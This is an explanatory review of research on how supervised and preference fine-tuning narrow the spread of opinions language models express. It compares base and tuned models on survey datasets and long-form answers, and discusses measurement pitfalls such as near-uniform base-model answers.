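# How preference fine-tuning narrows the opinions and viewpoints that language models express

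## What narrowing means and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers make chatbots in two phases. They first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then adjust the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which produces a *tuned model*.

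Narrowing is a fall in the spread of a model's answers, or in the number of viewpoints it expresses, after preference fine-tuning. If someone asks a base model a contested question many times, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable, the answers usually spread over several positions. The tuned model built from it tends to give one of those positions nearly every time. This is unobjectionable when a question has one correct answer, such as the temperature at which water boils. It matters more for politics and morals, because a great many people now put such questions to a handful of models. It also matters to social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling, because they often want to estimate the spread of opinion.

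### From base model to tuned model

The first phase of training, pretraining, uses most of the text. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the smaller one was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a shorter follow-up run. A base model is awkward to use because it continues text and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

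In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to imitate the answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the aim as making the model better at one very general task, following diverse instructions. Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version of Olmo 3, was trained on about 2.2 million such examples, some of which came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

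Developers then gather preferences. They take two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person working from written guidelines or another language model; some of Olmo 3's preference data come from the judgments of a GPT model. Preference fine-tuning means training on these choices, and there are two common ways of doing it:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a *reward model* to the choices. This is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to predict what raters would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A term called the KL penalty holds the model near the *reference model*, the version from which this stage started.
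- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It works on the pairs themselves and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Instruct had about 260,000 pairs at this stage.

Many recent pipelines also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, rather than from anyone's preference. The order of training stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then verifiable-reward training for OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Comparing a base model with its finished chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of three or four kinds of training.

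### What the two kinds of training aim at

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and that of the texts in which people take it up, 40% give A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. For each text, next-token training computes the *log loss*: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the writer actually wrote. If p(y) is the share of texts with answer y, and q(y) the model's probability for it, the average loss is

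L = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y).

A model whose probabilities equal the shares has an average loss of 1.85 bits. A model with 95% on A, 3% on B and 1% each on C and D has a low loss on the texts that give A but a high loss on the other 60%, for an average of 3.54 bits. Any other set of probabilities also gives a higher average loss than the exact shares. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives log loss as a standard example.

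*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the average log loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) therefore treats log loss as a measure of coverage. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to opinions in *Position*. If many internet users wrote a certain response to a question, next-token training pushes the model towards giving that response in proportion to how common it was.

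This holds in principle, and with conditions. The mix in question is that of the training text, and the people who write online are not a sample of any country. Errors also build up in longer outputs, because in training the model always predicts one token after genuine text, while in use it has to continue from its own. Nor can one count on a base model to sample to order. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave three base models explicit proportions to follow, and all three missed both of the uneven five-option targets. (Following stated proportions is a different task from reproducing the mix in one's training text, so this is a weak strike against the theory.)

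SFT uses the same loss, and the same reasoning applies, but the data are the curated examples. If those contain one careful answer per question, all in the same voice, a model that imitates them perfectly will be narrow.

Preference fine-tuning trains a model to give answers that raters prefer, rather than to match how often people give each answer. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.0, B 0.9, C 0.8 and D 0.7. A model that answers in the same proportions as people earns 0.90 on average, and a model that always answers A earns 1.0. The average score is therefore highest when the model always gives the top answer, however small its lead. The KL penalty usually stops the model short of that point. DPO has no explicit scores, but it trains on preference pairs, which record which answer a rater liked better, not how many people hold each view. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated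 on Concepts* (2025), theory predicts well-calibrated probabilities for pretraining and SFT and gives "no reason to expect" them after RLHF, DPO or verifiable-reward training, although it does not rule them out. This lack of a guarantee does not show that narrowing occurs, which has to be measured after deciding what a good spread of answers would be.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues offer three standards. A model is *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a group of people if it is as likely as the group to give each response to a prompt. On the question above, it would answer A in 40% of runs and D in 10%.

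*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers. A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains the whole window, and so is a single response that includes all of those answers.

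The third standard, *steerable pluralism*, is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought, when asked.

A model can meet one standard and fail another, and Sorensen and colleagues note that distributional and Overton pluralism may be at odds. Distributional pluralism would have the model answer with D alone one time in ten, while Overton pluralism would have it present all four answers every time. A model that matches the distribution of people's opinions will also express harmful ones as often as people hold them. The Overton standard requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance.

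Whether a model meets the distributional standard also depends on which people it is compared with. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that gives each group the other's rate is off by 60 percentage points for both groups, yet it matches the 50% rate of the whole population exactly.

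### Measuring spread and distance

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H = −Σ q(y) log₂ q(y). It is 0 bits when a model always gives the same answer and 2 bits when four answers are equally likely. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers often divide entropy by its maximum possible value, which gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1. Entropy does not compare a model's answers with people's, so a model that puts 95% of its probability on the answer people choose least often can have the same entropy as one that puts 95% on the answer they choose most often.

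*Total variation distance* measures how much two distributions of answers, p and q, differ: TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|. It is the share of answers you would have to move from one option to another to turn the first distribution into the second, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. For scale, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that human annotators who guessed how other groups of people would answer were off by 0.250 on average, and that GPT-4 was off by 0.204 when it stated its estimates as percentages.

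*Jensen–Shannon distance* has a similar purpose. It is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their mean. With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1, and unlike plain KL divergence it stays finite when a model gives an answer zero probability. Some papers omit the square root and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

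The four-option question again, now with a base model, a tuned model and a random guesser, all of them invented:

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from people | Jensen–Shannon distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.85 | – | – |
| Base model | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tuned model | 95% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
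| Random guesser | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Of the three, only the tuned model has a clear favourite, and the public favours the same answer. It still scores far worse than the random guesser, which uses no information about the question or about people. So a base model may be closer to the public than its tuned version because it resembles the public, or only because it spreads its answers roughly evenly.

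Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire on matters such as health insurance and employment. They presented the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) and averaged the results, because many models favour whichever option is labelled A. After this correction, the base models' answers were almost uniform, regardless of the question. Overall, every model, including the tuned ones, was closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4 resembled the census most, but was closer to it than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

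The same researchers found that, on opinion surveys, a model seems to best represent groups whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), for example, Mongolia ranks second of 66 countries and regions in closeness to a tuned OLMo model because Mongolian answers in that survey are close to evenly spread.

One safeguard is to shuffle a model's probabilities among the options, as Sorensen and colleagues did in their comparison of base and tuned models. Shuffling leaves the entropy unchanged but destroys any match in content. If the tuned model in the table had its percentages in reverse order, its entropy would still be 0.35 bits, but its distance from people would rise from 0.55 to 0.85. The actual distance is 0.30 lower because the model favours the option that people choose most often.

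Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can also have a small distance and still leave out a view. A model that answered 50/30/20/0 would score 0.10, the same as the base model, but would never give the answer that one person in ten holds.

### Viewpoint coverage

Percentages over fixed options don't work for long written answers, so researchers use *viewpoint coverage*, the share of the views people hold on a question that the model's output expresses. Wu and Bodhwani also measure *validity*, the share of the views in the output that people actually hold. If a response to the four-option question presents A, B and a fifth position that nobody holds, its coverage is 2 out of 4 and its validity is 2 out of 3. Validity is needed because a model could raise its coverage just by listing more positions.

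The hard part of measuring narrowing is deciding what counts as a view and when a text expresses it. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts individual opinions from real crowd discussions, clusters them, and has a model judge which clusters a response expresses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another benchmark, OP-Bench, which has 60 questions, each with users' free-text opinions grouped into clusters. In the original version, a judge model estimates whether a user would feel that the *whole* response represents their own view. A response that sets out four positions fairly can do badly on that test, since no user holds all four. The paper therefore changes the judge's instructions so that a response gets credit for including the user's view among others. It presents this as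 an adjusted setting and not as a replacement for the benchmark, which seems right, because the two versions measure different things.

### Variation between runs and variety within a response

Two questions are easy to confuse here: whether a model's answer varies when someone asks again, and whether one response contains several views.

Researchers can measure a model's distribution of answers in several ways. They can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, which gives the *sampled distribution*. They can take the model's probabilities for the option letters directly. Or they can ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option, which gives the *described distribution*. Jang and colleagues show that the sampled and described distributions can differ widely. They told GPT-4o to produce A 70% of the time and B 30%, one answer per call, and it gave A in all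 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%.

For longer text, Karouzos and colleagues generate 16 responses to each prompt and use numerical representations of the sentences to measure how much the responses differ in meaning. From the same representations they calculate an effective number of distinct responses, which ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. Two paragraphs on the same subject can score as similar on such a measure even if they take opposite sides, so it helps that they also use a classifier to check pairs of responses for contradiction.

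The viewpoints a model expresses can vary within a single response or between responses to the same prompt. A tuned model might write nearly the same balanced overview of views A, B, C and D every time. A base model might give one blunt opinion in each response and a different one the next time, so its variety is visible only across many responses. Someone who asks once for advice depends on the range of views in that one response, while a researcher who pools thousands of responses into a simulated survey depends on the variation between them. Multiple-choice surveys of models measure only variation between responses, because each answer is a single letter and can express only one view.

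## Survey answers before and after tuning

Polling organisations have recorded how people answer thousands of questions. Researchers can put the same questions to a base model and its tuned version, and see whose answers are closer to the public's. In most of these comparisons, the tuned version gives a narrower spread of answers and is further from the public. It is harder to tell whether base models come closer because they reflect public opinion or only because they answer more or less at random.

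### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 polls by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, into a dataset called OpinionQA. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as gun rights, religion and automation, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four base and five tuned. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option letter as its next token, excluded the "refused" option, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

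The options in most survey questions have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". Total variation distance ignores this order. If every respondent says "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores as badly as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also counts how many steps along the scale the probability has to move. They divided it by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so 1 is a perfect match. On the invented question from the previous section, if A to D form a scale, the base model scores 0.92, the random guesser 0.83 and the tuned model 0.69.

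OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for how closely its answers matched those of Americans who call themselves moderates. The tuned models text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 scored 0.716, 0.763 and 0.705. All three also scored below davinci for conservatives and liberals. Tuning doesn't always have this effect. AI21's base model scored 0.810 with moderates and its tuned version 0.804, and the tuned version scored very slightly higher with liberals.

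The most heavily tuned OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with a sharpened version of each political group's answers, in which nearly all the weight fell on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which matches the majority view among Democrats but leaves out the Democrats who disagreed.

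Two things weaken these results as evidence about tuning. First, OpenAI's models don't form clean before-and-after pairs, because text-davinci-002 descends from code-davinci-002, not davinci, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. Second, according to the paper's list of models, OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, so preference fine-tuning can't explain its lower score.

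In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method beyond the United States. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and each country's.

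"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" examines a single Anthropic model, tuned with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a short list of written principles. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. On sex between unmarried adults, about 31% of both Americans and Russians called it morally unacceptable, while the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%.

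The main experiments have no base model for comparison, so these striking gaps show that a tuned model was narrow but not that tuning narrowed it. Durmus and colleagues did vary the amount of RLHF training and were surprised to find no strong effect on *whose* opinions the model's answers most resembled. This doesn't rule out narrowing, because a model could stay closest to Americans throughout training while it increasingly gave one American answer.

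### Base and tuned versions side by side

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models from the LLaMA, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families with tuned models built from them (or, for GPT-3, probably built from them). They compared the models' answers with those of Americans and Japanese on 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that both groups had answered, and also compared the models with Germans. They then used the Machine Personality Inventory, 120 statements such as "make friends easily" that respondents rate from very accurate to very inaccurate, with human answers from around the world.

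The researchers put three answered questions in front of each survey question, so that the natural continuation, even for a base model, was an option letter. They ran five versions of the prompt, with randomly chosen answers in the examples, and averaged the probabilities. Lower distances in this table mean a closer match with people:

| Base model → tuned model | Tuning | Distance from US answers | Distance on personality test | Entropy on opinion questions |
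|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | SFT | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | SFT | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | RLHF | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | RLHF | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | unknown | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

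With Japan and Germany included, the tuned model's answers are further from people's than the untuned model's in 23 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because the researchers compared each model's one set of answers with all three countries. For scale, American and Japanese answers are 0.26 apart. Llama 2 13B was already further than that from American answers before tuning, and about twice as far afterward.

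GPT-3 is the exception. On the personality test, the tuned model's answers were much closer to people's than the base model's were (a distance of 0.44 against 0.60). They were also slightly more varied (an entropy of 0.90 against 0.82), so tuning did not narrow them. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution with both GPT-3 results because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and they could not confirm that davinci-002 is the base of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

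Entropy measures how widely answers are spread, and it averaged 0.99 for Americans' own answers. Every base model spread its answers more widely than Americans do, and tuning left every model except Alpaca with less spread than Americans. Llama 2 13B, for example, went from 0.20 above the American average to 0.48 below it.

Alpaca and Tulu had only supervised fine-tuning, and Tulu's answers narrowed about as much as those of the models trained with RLHF. The comparison is therefore evidence about tuning as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

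### Differences between people and differences within them

Suppose half of survey respondents associate the word "fame" with gold and half with red. They may be split into two groups with different views, or everyone may be unsure and would answer differently if asked again. The entropy of the answers is the same in both cases, but only in the first do people hold different views.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, designed two tests to separate these cases. One uses data from earlier researchers, who asked people twice which colour they associate with each of 199 words. Two people's answers differed more than one person's two answers, whereas the differences would be about equal if everyone drew on the same mental mix of colours. The size of this gap gives a diversity score, on which the human average is 15.82. Murthy and colleagues simulated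 150 respondents with each model by varying the prompt or the randomness of sampling, and asked each simulated respondent twice.

In the other test, respondents judged which of two animals, or of two US politicians, was more similar to a third. A clustering method estimated the probability that respondents held more than one version of a concept. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

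No model reached the human score on colours, and only a few models, all without preference fine-tuning, reached it on concepts. Preference fine-tuning lowered diversity in both tests, by an estimated 0.495 on the colour score and about 8 percentage points on the probability of multiple concepts. The Gemma pair was an exception under some settings. The models also failed to reproduce people's greater disagreement about politicians than about animals.

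Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after preference fine-tuning. Most of the "before" models had already been through instruction tuning. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped it from both tests. The remaining pairs provide evidence that preference fine-tuning narrows a model further after earlier tuning, a step that the other studies in this section don't isolate. In all of these pairs, however, the preferences came from AI judges, so the results don't show whether human preferences would have the same effect.

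### Calibration and random numbers

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70 of every 100 answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. Durmus and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that models trained with RLHF tend to be less calibrated than pretrained models and to spread their probability less evenly over the options in multiple-choice questions.

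Sorensen and colleagues describe distributional pluralism as a form of calibration in which a model's probabilities are compared with a population's answers instead of the correct ones. If tuning makes probabilities too extreme on questions of fact, it may well do the same on questions of opinion. But a loss of calibration on facts is only indirect evidence that a model expresses fewer viewpoints, because a trivia question has one right answer and a model can give it 99% without leaving out anyone's opinion.

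A request for a random number is a cleaner test because the correct probabilities are known exactly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asks models for a random integer from 1 to N, where N is between 5 and 100. The study calculates each integer's probability directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops, so there is no sampling error.

Of 18 families of open models, 15 had a base version and a tuned version that both gave usable answers. With N = 30, the tuned version was further from uniform in all 15. The distances here are total variation distances, with a maximum of about 0.97:

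| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B (smallest change) | 0.145 | 0.260 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.784 |
| Gemma 3 4B (largest change) | 0.135 | 0.966 |

The tuned Gemma 3 4B gave the number 17 a probability of 0.9996, while its base version gave it slightly less than 1 in 30. The usual sampling settings don't explain this concentration, because discarding the least likely answers, as many applications do, added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

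Ansari also found that tuned models don't all give the same number most often. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, and the base model's most likely number did not predict the tuned model's. Tuned models were alike in almost never giving 1, N or, in the longest range, a multiple of ten. If opinions behave the same way, each tuned model could give a narrow range of answers that differed from model to model, and a person who consulted several of them would still see some variety. This is speculation, because choosing a number does not express an opinion.

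There are reasons to be cautious about the 15 out of 15 result. Eight of the pairs come from one family, Alibaba's Qwen, so they aren't independent. No model had more than 8 billion parameters. The study also could not make the prompt formats identical. The base models were given two worked examples followed by the question, while the tuned models were given a chat message with the start of the reply filled in. People don't choose digits uniformly either. In psychological studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people who had to name a digit from 0 to 9 chose 7.

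### Do base models only look human?

As the previous section noted, base models may look closer to the public only because their answers are nearly uniform, which is what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on US census questions. If the same is true of opinion surveys, the base models in these comparisons didn't represent the public, and tuning removed only noise.

Several details in the studies above fit this explanation:

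- OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, has 350 million parameters and davinci has 175 billion. Ada scored higher than davinci, and higher than every other model, with all the political and income groups in OpinionQA. It would be odd if a model 500 times smaller knew more about American opinion. It would not be odd if it were closer to a random guesser, which scored 0.83 on the invented question above. (Ada's scores with the five political groups run from 0.79 to 0.82.)
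- Santurkar and colleagues found that all the base models resembled the same groups, including people on low incomes, and suggest that the models learned from similar pools of internet writers. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that models tend to look most like whichever groups answer most evenly, and this may be all that the base models have in common.
- Reading off probabilities can make a model look balanced when it is hardly answering. In Ansari's data the base version of Mistral 7B had the most nearly uniform distribution of all, at 0.061, but only 2.7% of its probability was on valid answers. The study excluded it for that reason. Santurkar and colleagues rescaled probabilities in a similar way, and their models put on average at least 30% of their probability on the listed options, with higher figures for tuned models.

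Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the answer options rearranged and report that their results held. This doesn't resolve the objection, because a base model whose answers even out when the options are rearranged will still score higher than a model that puts 99% on one option, as a result of that even spread. The check shows that the ranking of models is stable but leaves open why base models rank higher.

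The most direct test is the shuffling check from the previous section, which preserves a model's spread but not its match with people. Sorensen and colleagues report the results in an appendix, and the table below is calculated from their published distances for the American answers. The first two columns show how much the distance increased with tuning, before and after the shuffle. The last two show how much the shuffle increased each model's distance.

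| Tuned model | Increase with tuning, real labels | Increase with tuning, shuffled labels | Added by shuffling, base | Added by shuffling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Tulu | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

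The gap between base and tuned models is at least as large after the shuffle as before it. For Llama 2 13B it is 0.16 both times. So the loss of spread is enough to explain all of the tuned models' extra distance from the public. These results give no sign that base models are better at identifying which answers people favour.

There is no sign that tuned models are worse than base models at identifying popular answers. If a model had no information about which options are popular, shuffling its answers should make little difference to its distance from the human responses. Shuffling increased that distance for every model, and by at least as much for the tuned models as for the base models. The comparison is rough, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option gains more from picking a popular one. Still, the most natural reading is that tuned models can identify the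 common answer but give it far too often.

The shuffle also suggests that base models do more than answer at random, because it reduced their similarity to people by 0.07 to 0.14 and would not have affected a purely random answerer. Sorensen and colleagues conclude cautiously that there "might be some effect of similarity" beyond entropy, and call for more investigation. Option order could account for part of the drop. If a base model favours the first option whatever the question, and people also often choose the first option, shuffling will break that match too. The randomisation that Sorensen and colleagues describe applies to the answers in the worked examples, so it wouldn't remove this bias.

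Murthy and colleagues give another reason not to equate variation in answers with a range of views. In their similarity test, two people chosen at random agreed about half the time. Simulated respondents agreed about as often or less, so their answers varied a lot, but the clustering method usually found only one version of each concept among them. People who disagree on one comparison also tend to disagree on related ones, whereas most of the models' disagreements looked random.

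Part of the original finding still stands. Tuning reduced the entropy of opinion answers in all six of Sorensen's comparisons, and the objection doesn't account for this, because entropy doesn't depend on whether the answers match anyone's. Most of the tuned models' answers also varied less than people's, which is a fault whatever the base model was like. On the democracy question, a model that gives a 1.35% probability to an answer that 41% of Americans choose misrepresents Americans, even if its base model would have come closer by guessing.

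Opinion surveys haven't shown that base models start with an accurate picture of public opinion that tuning then destroys. A social scientist who simulated a population with a base model instead of its tuned version would get more varied answers, but would need separate evidence that the variation reflects real differences in that population.

### What the missing base models leave untested

All of these comparisons need the base version of the model, and many developers don't publish it. Ansari's study included Microsoft's Phi-4-mini among its 18 models but could not pair it with a base version, because none is public. The makers of the leading closed models usually withhold both the base version and the full set of answer probabilities. Outsiders can still measure how narrow such a model's opinions are by sampling its answers, but they can't tell whether the narrowness came from the pretraining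 text, from supervised or preference fine-tuning, or from instructions the developer adds to each conversation.

The evidence from matched pairs lags behind the models that people use. Sorensen's pairs date from 2024 or earlier. Ansari's are newer and include Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but the models are small and the study doesn't measure opinions.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are also harder to survey using next-token probabilities. Qwen3 does this by default, so the chance that its next token is an answer is practically zero, and Ansari had to switch the reasoning off. Probabilities measured with reasoning off may not describe the model in normal use. To avoid this, researchers would have to sample complete replies and decide how to treat a base model that doesn't reason in this way.

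Some newer work examines only tuned models. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 a six-item psychological questionnaire with a five-point scale. When the model had no description of a person to imitate, its answers had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 bits for a panel of 2,058 people. It put 60% of its answers on the midpoint and never used the second or fourth point on the scale. The result shows that the answers of a much larger model than those in the matched pairs are also too narrow. Meta has published the base version of Llama 3.1, so giving it the same six items, with the order of the options varied, would show how much of the shortfall in entropy came with tuning.

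## Whether long answers lose viewpoints too

The survey questions in the previous section allow only one view per answer. Chatbot answers are usually several paragraphs long, which leaves room for all the main positions. A tuned model could therefore write almost the same answer every time without losing any viewpoints, if that answer included the views a base model would spread over many answers.

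Early work on free text mostly measured how much the answers varied. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) trace the concern about lost variety partly to *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024). They cite it for a trade-off between quality and diversity on tasks such as summarisation, and for the finding that SFT reduces diversity less than RLHF does. Variety can fall among several answers to one prompt, or across different prompts if a model writes about everything in the same way, but neither drop shows whether a viewpoint has disappeared.

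### One overview in place of several opinions

Lake and colleagues asked whether tuned models leave content out or pack it into fewer, longer texts. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat on two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A good answer often explains why it depends. LIMA-OE has 50 questions with many valid answers, such as who the greatest woman in history is.

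The researchers drew five answers to each question from each model. They also tried the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which makes it behave more like an assistant without any training. Their measure of similarity was word overlap: the number of distinct word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness. These are the results for ConflictingQA:

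| Model | Word overlap between answers to the same question | Average length (base model = 1) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.17 | 1 | 2.21 |
| Llama 2, base with worked examples | 0.23 | 5.5 | 4.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 11.1 | 4.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 2.6 | 4.37 |

On LIMA-OE, the overlap rose from 0.11 for the base model to 0.34 for Llama 2 Chat, so the tuned model repeated itself more, as earlier work had found. Its answers were also 3.7 times as long as the base model's.

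To see what tuning had removed, Lake and colleagues compared each tuned answer with five base-model answers. They measured the word overlap of each pair and asked GPT-4 to rate how much of the base answer the tuned answer already contained, from 1 (the base answer was completely new information) to 5 (it was redundant). On LIMA-OE, the base answers with the most new content tended to get low helpfulness ratings, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what was in the tuned answer. The researchers concluded that the tuned model loses little high-quality information.

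Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the stance of every ConflictingQA answer as "yes", "no", "both" (presents both perspectives) or "other" (off topic or doesn't answer the question). Most of the base model's answers were labelled "yes" or "no". The tuned model's answers were labelled "both" much more often, and its five answers to a question were much more likely to share a label. They describe this as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism, meaning that the answers differ less from one another but each covers more perspectives.

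If Lake and colleagues are right, some of the narrowing in surveys comes from the format. A model that would naturally reply that people disagree can't say so when it must choose between A, B, C and D. Lake and colleagues don't claim this themselves. They say the loss of diversity in answers to subjective survey questions involves a different notion of diversity, which they did not explore.

### What counts as a lost view

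The conclusion that tuning removes only unhelpful content depends on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. One of the paper's examples of an omitted answer, a block of computer-readable data that doesn't address the question, is clearly unhelpful. But GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, and it may also have rated blunt, one-sided answers low for that reason. Lake and colleagues reviewed a small number of GPT-4's quality ratings and generally agreed with how it ranked the answers. Their agreement is good evidence that GPT-4 can identify junk, but weaker evidence that it rates unpopular opinions fairly, since people who hold those opinions would be better judges. The result also comes from LIMA-OE, which includes many requests for advice on topics where little is in dispute, such as how to manage one's time.

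Differences in length also distort the word-overlap measure. Suppose a base answer has 30 distinct word stems, and a tuned answer has 300, including all of those 30. Nothing is missing from the tuned answer, but the overlap is only 30 out of 300, or 0.10. Short answers therefore look like new content by this measure. They probably also look unhelpful, so apparent new content and unhelpfulness would be correlated even if tuning had removed nothing. GPT-4's rating of whether one answer contains the other avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence.

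The tuned model also had more words in which to present both sides. On ConflictingQA, the five base answers together were less than half as long as one answer from Llama 2 Chat. A fairer test would give both models the same number of words. Stance labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo could have helped, because its answers were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and even more alike, but the researchers labelled stances only for the Llama 2 models. It is therefore unclear whether a tuned model that writes briefly also presents both sides.

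The labels can't show whether an overview keeps minority views, because "both" covers only yes and no. In the invented four-option question from the first section, an answer that presented only A and B would cover the views of 70% of people and leave out C and D. An answer can also count as "both" if it spends three paragraphs on one side and half a sentence on the other. For some questions, including the one about Noah's Ark, presenting both sides may not be an improvement.

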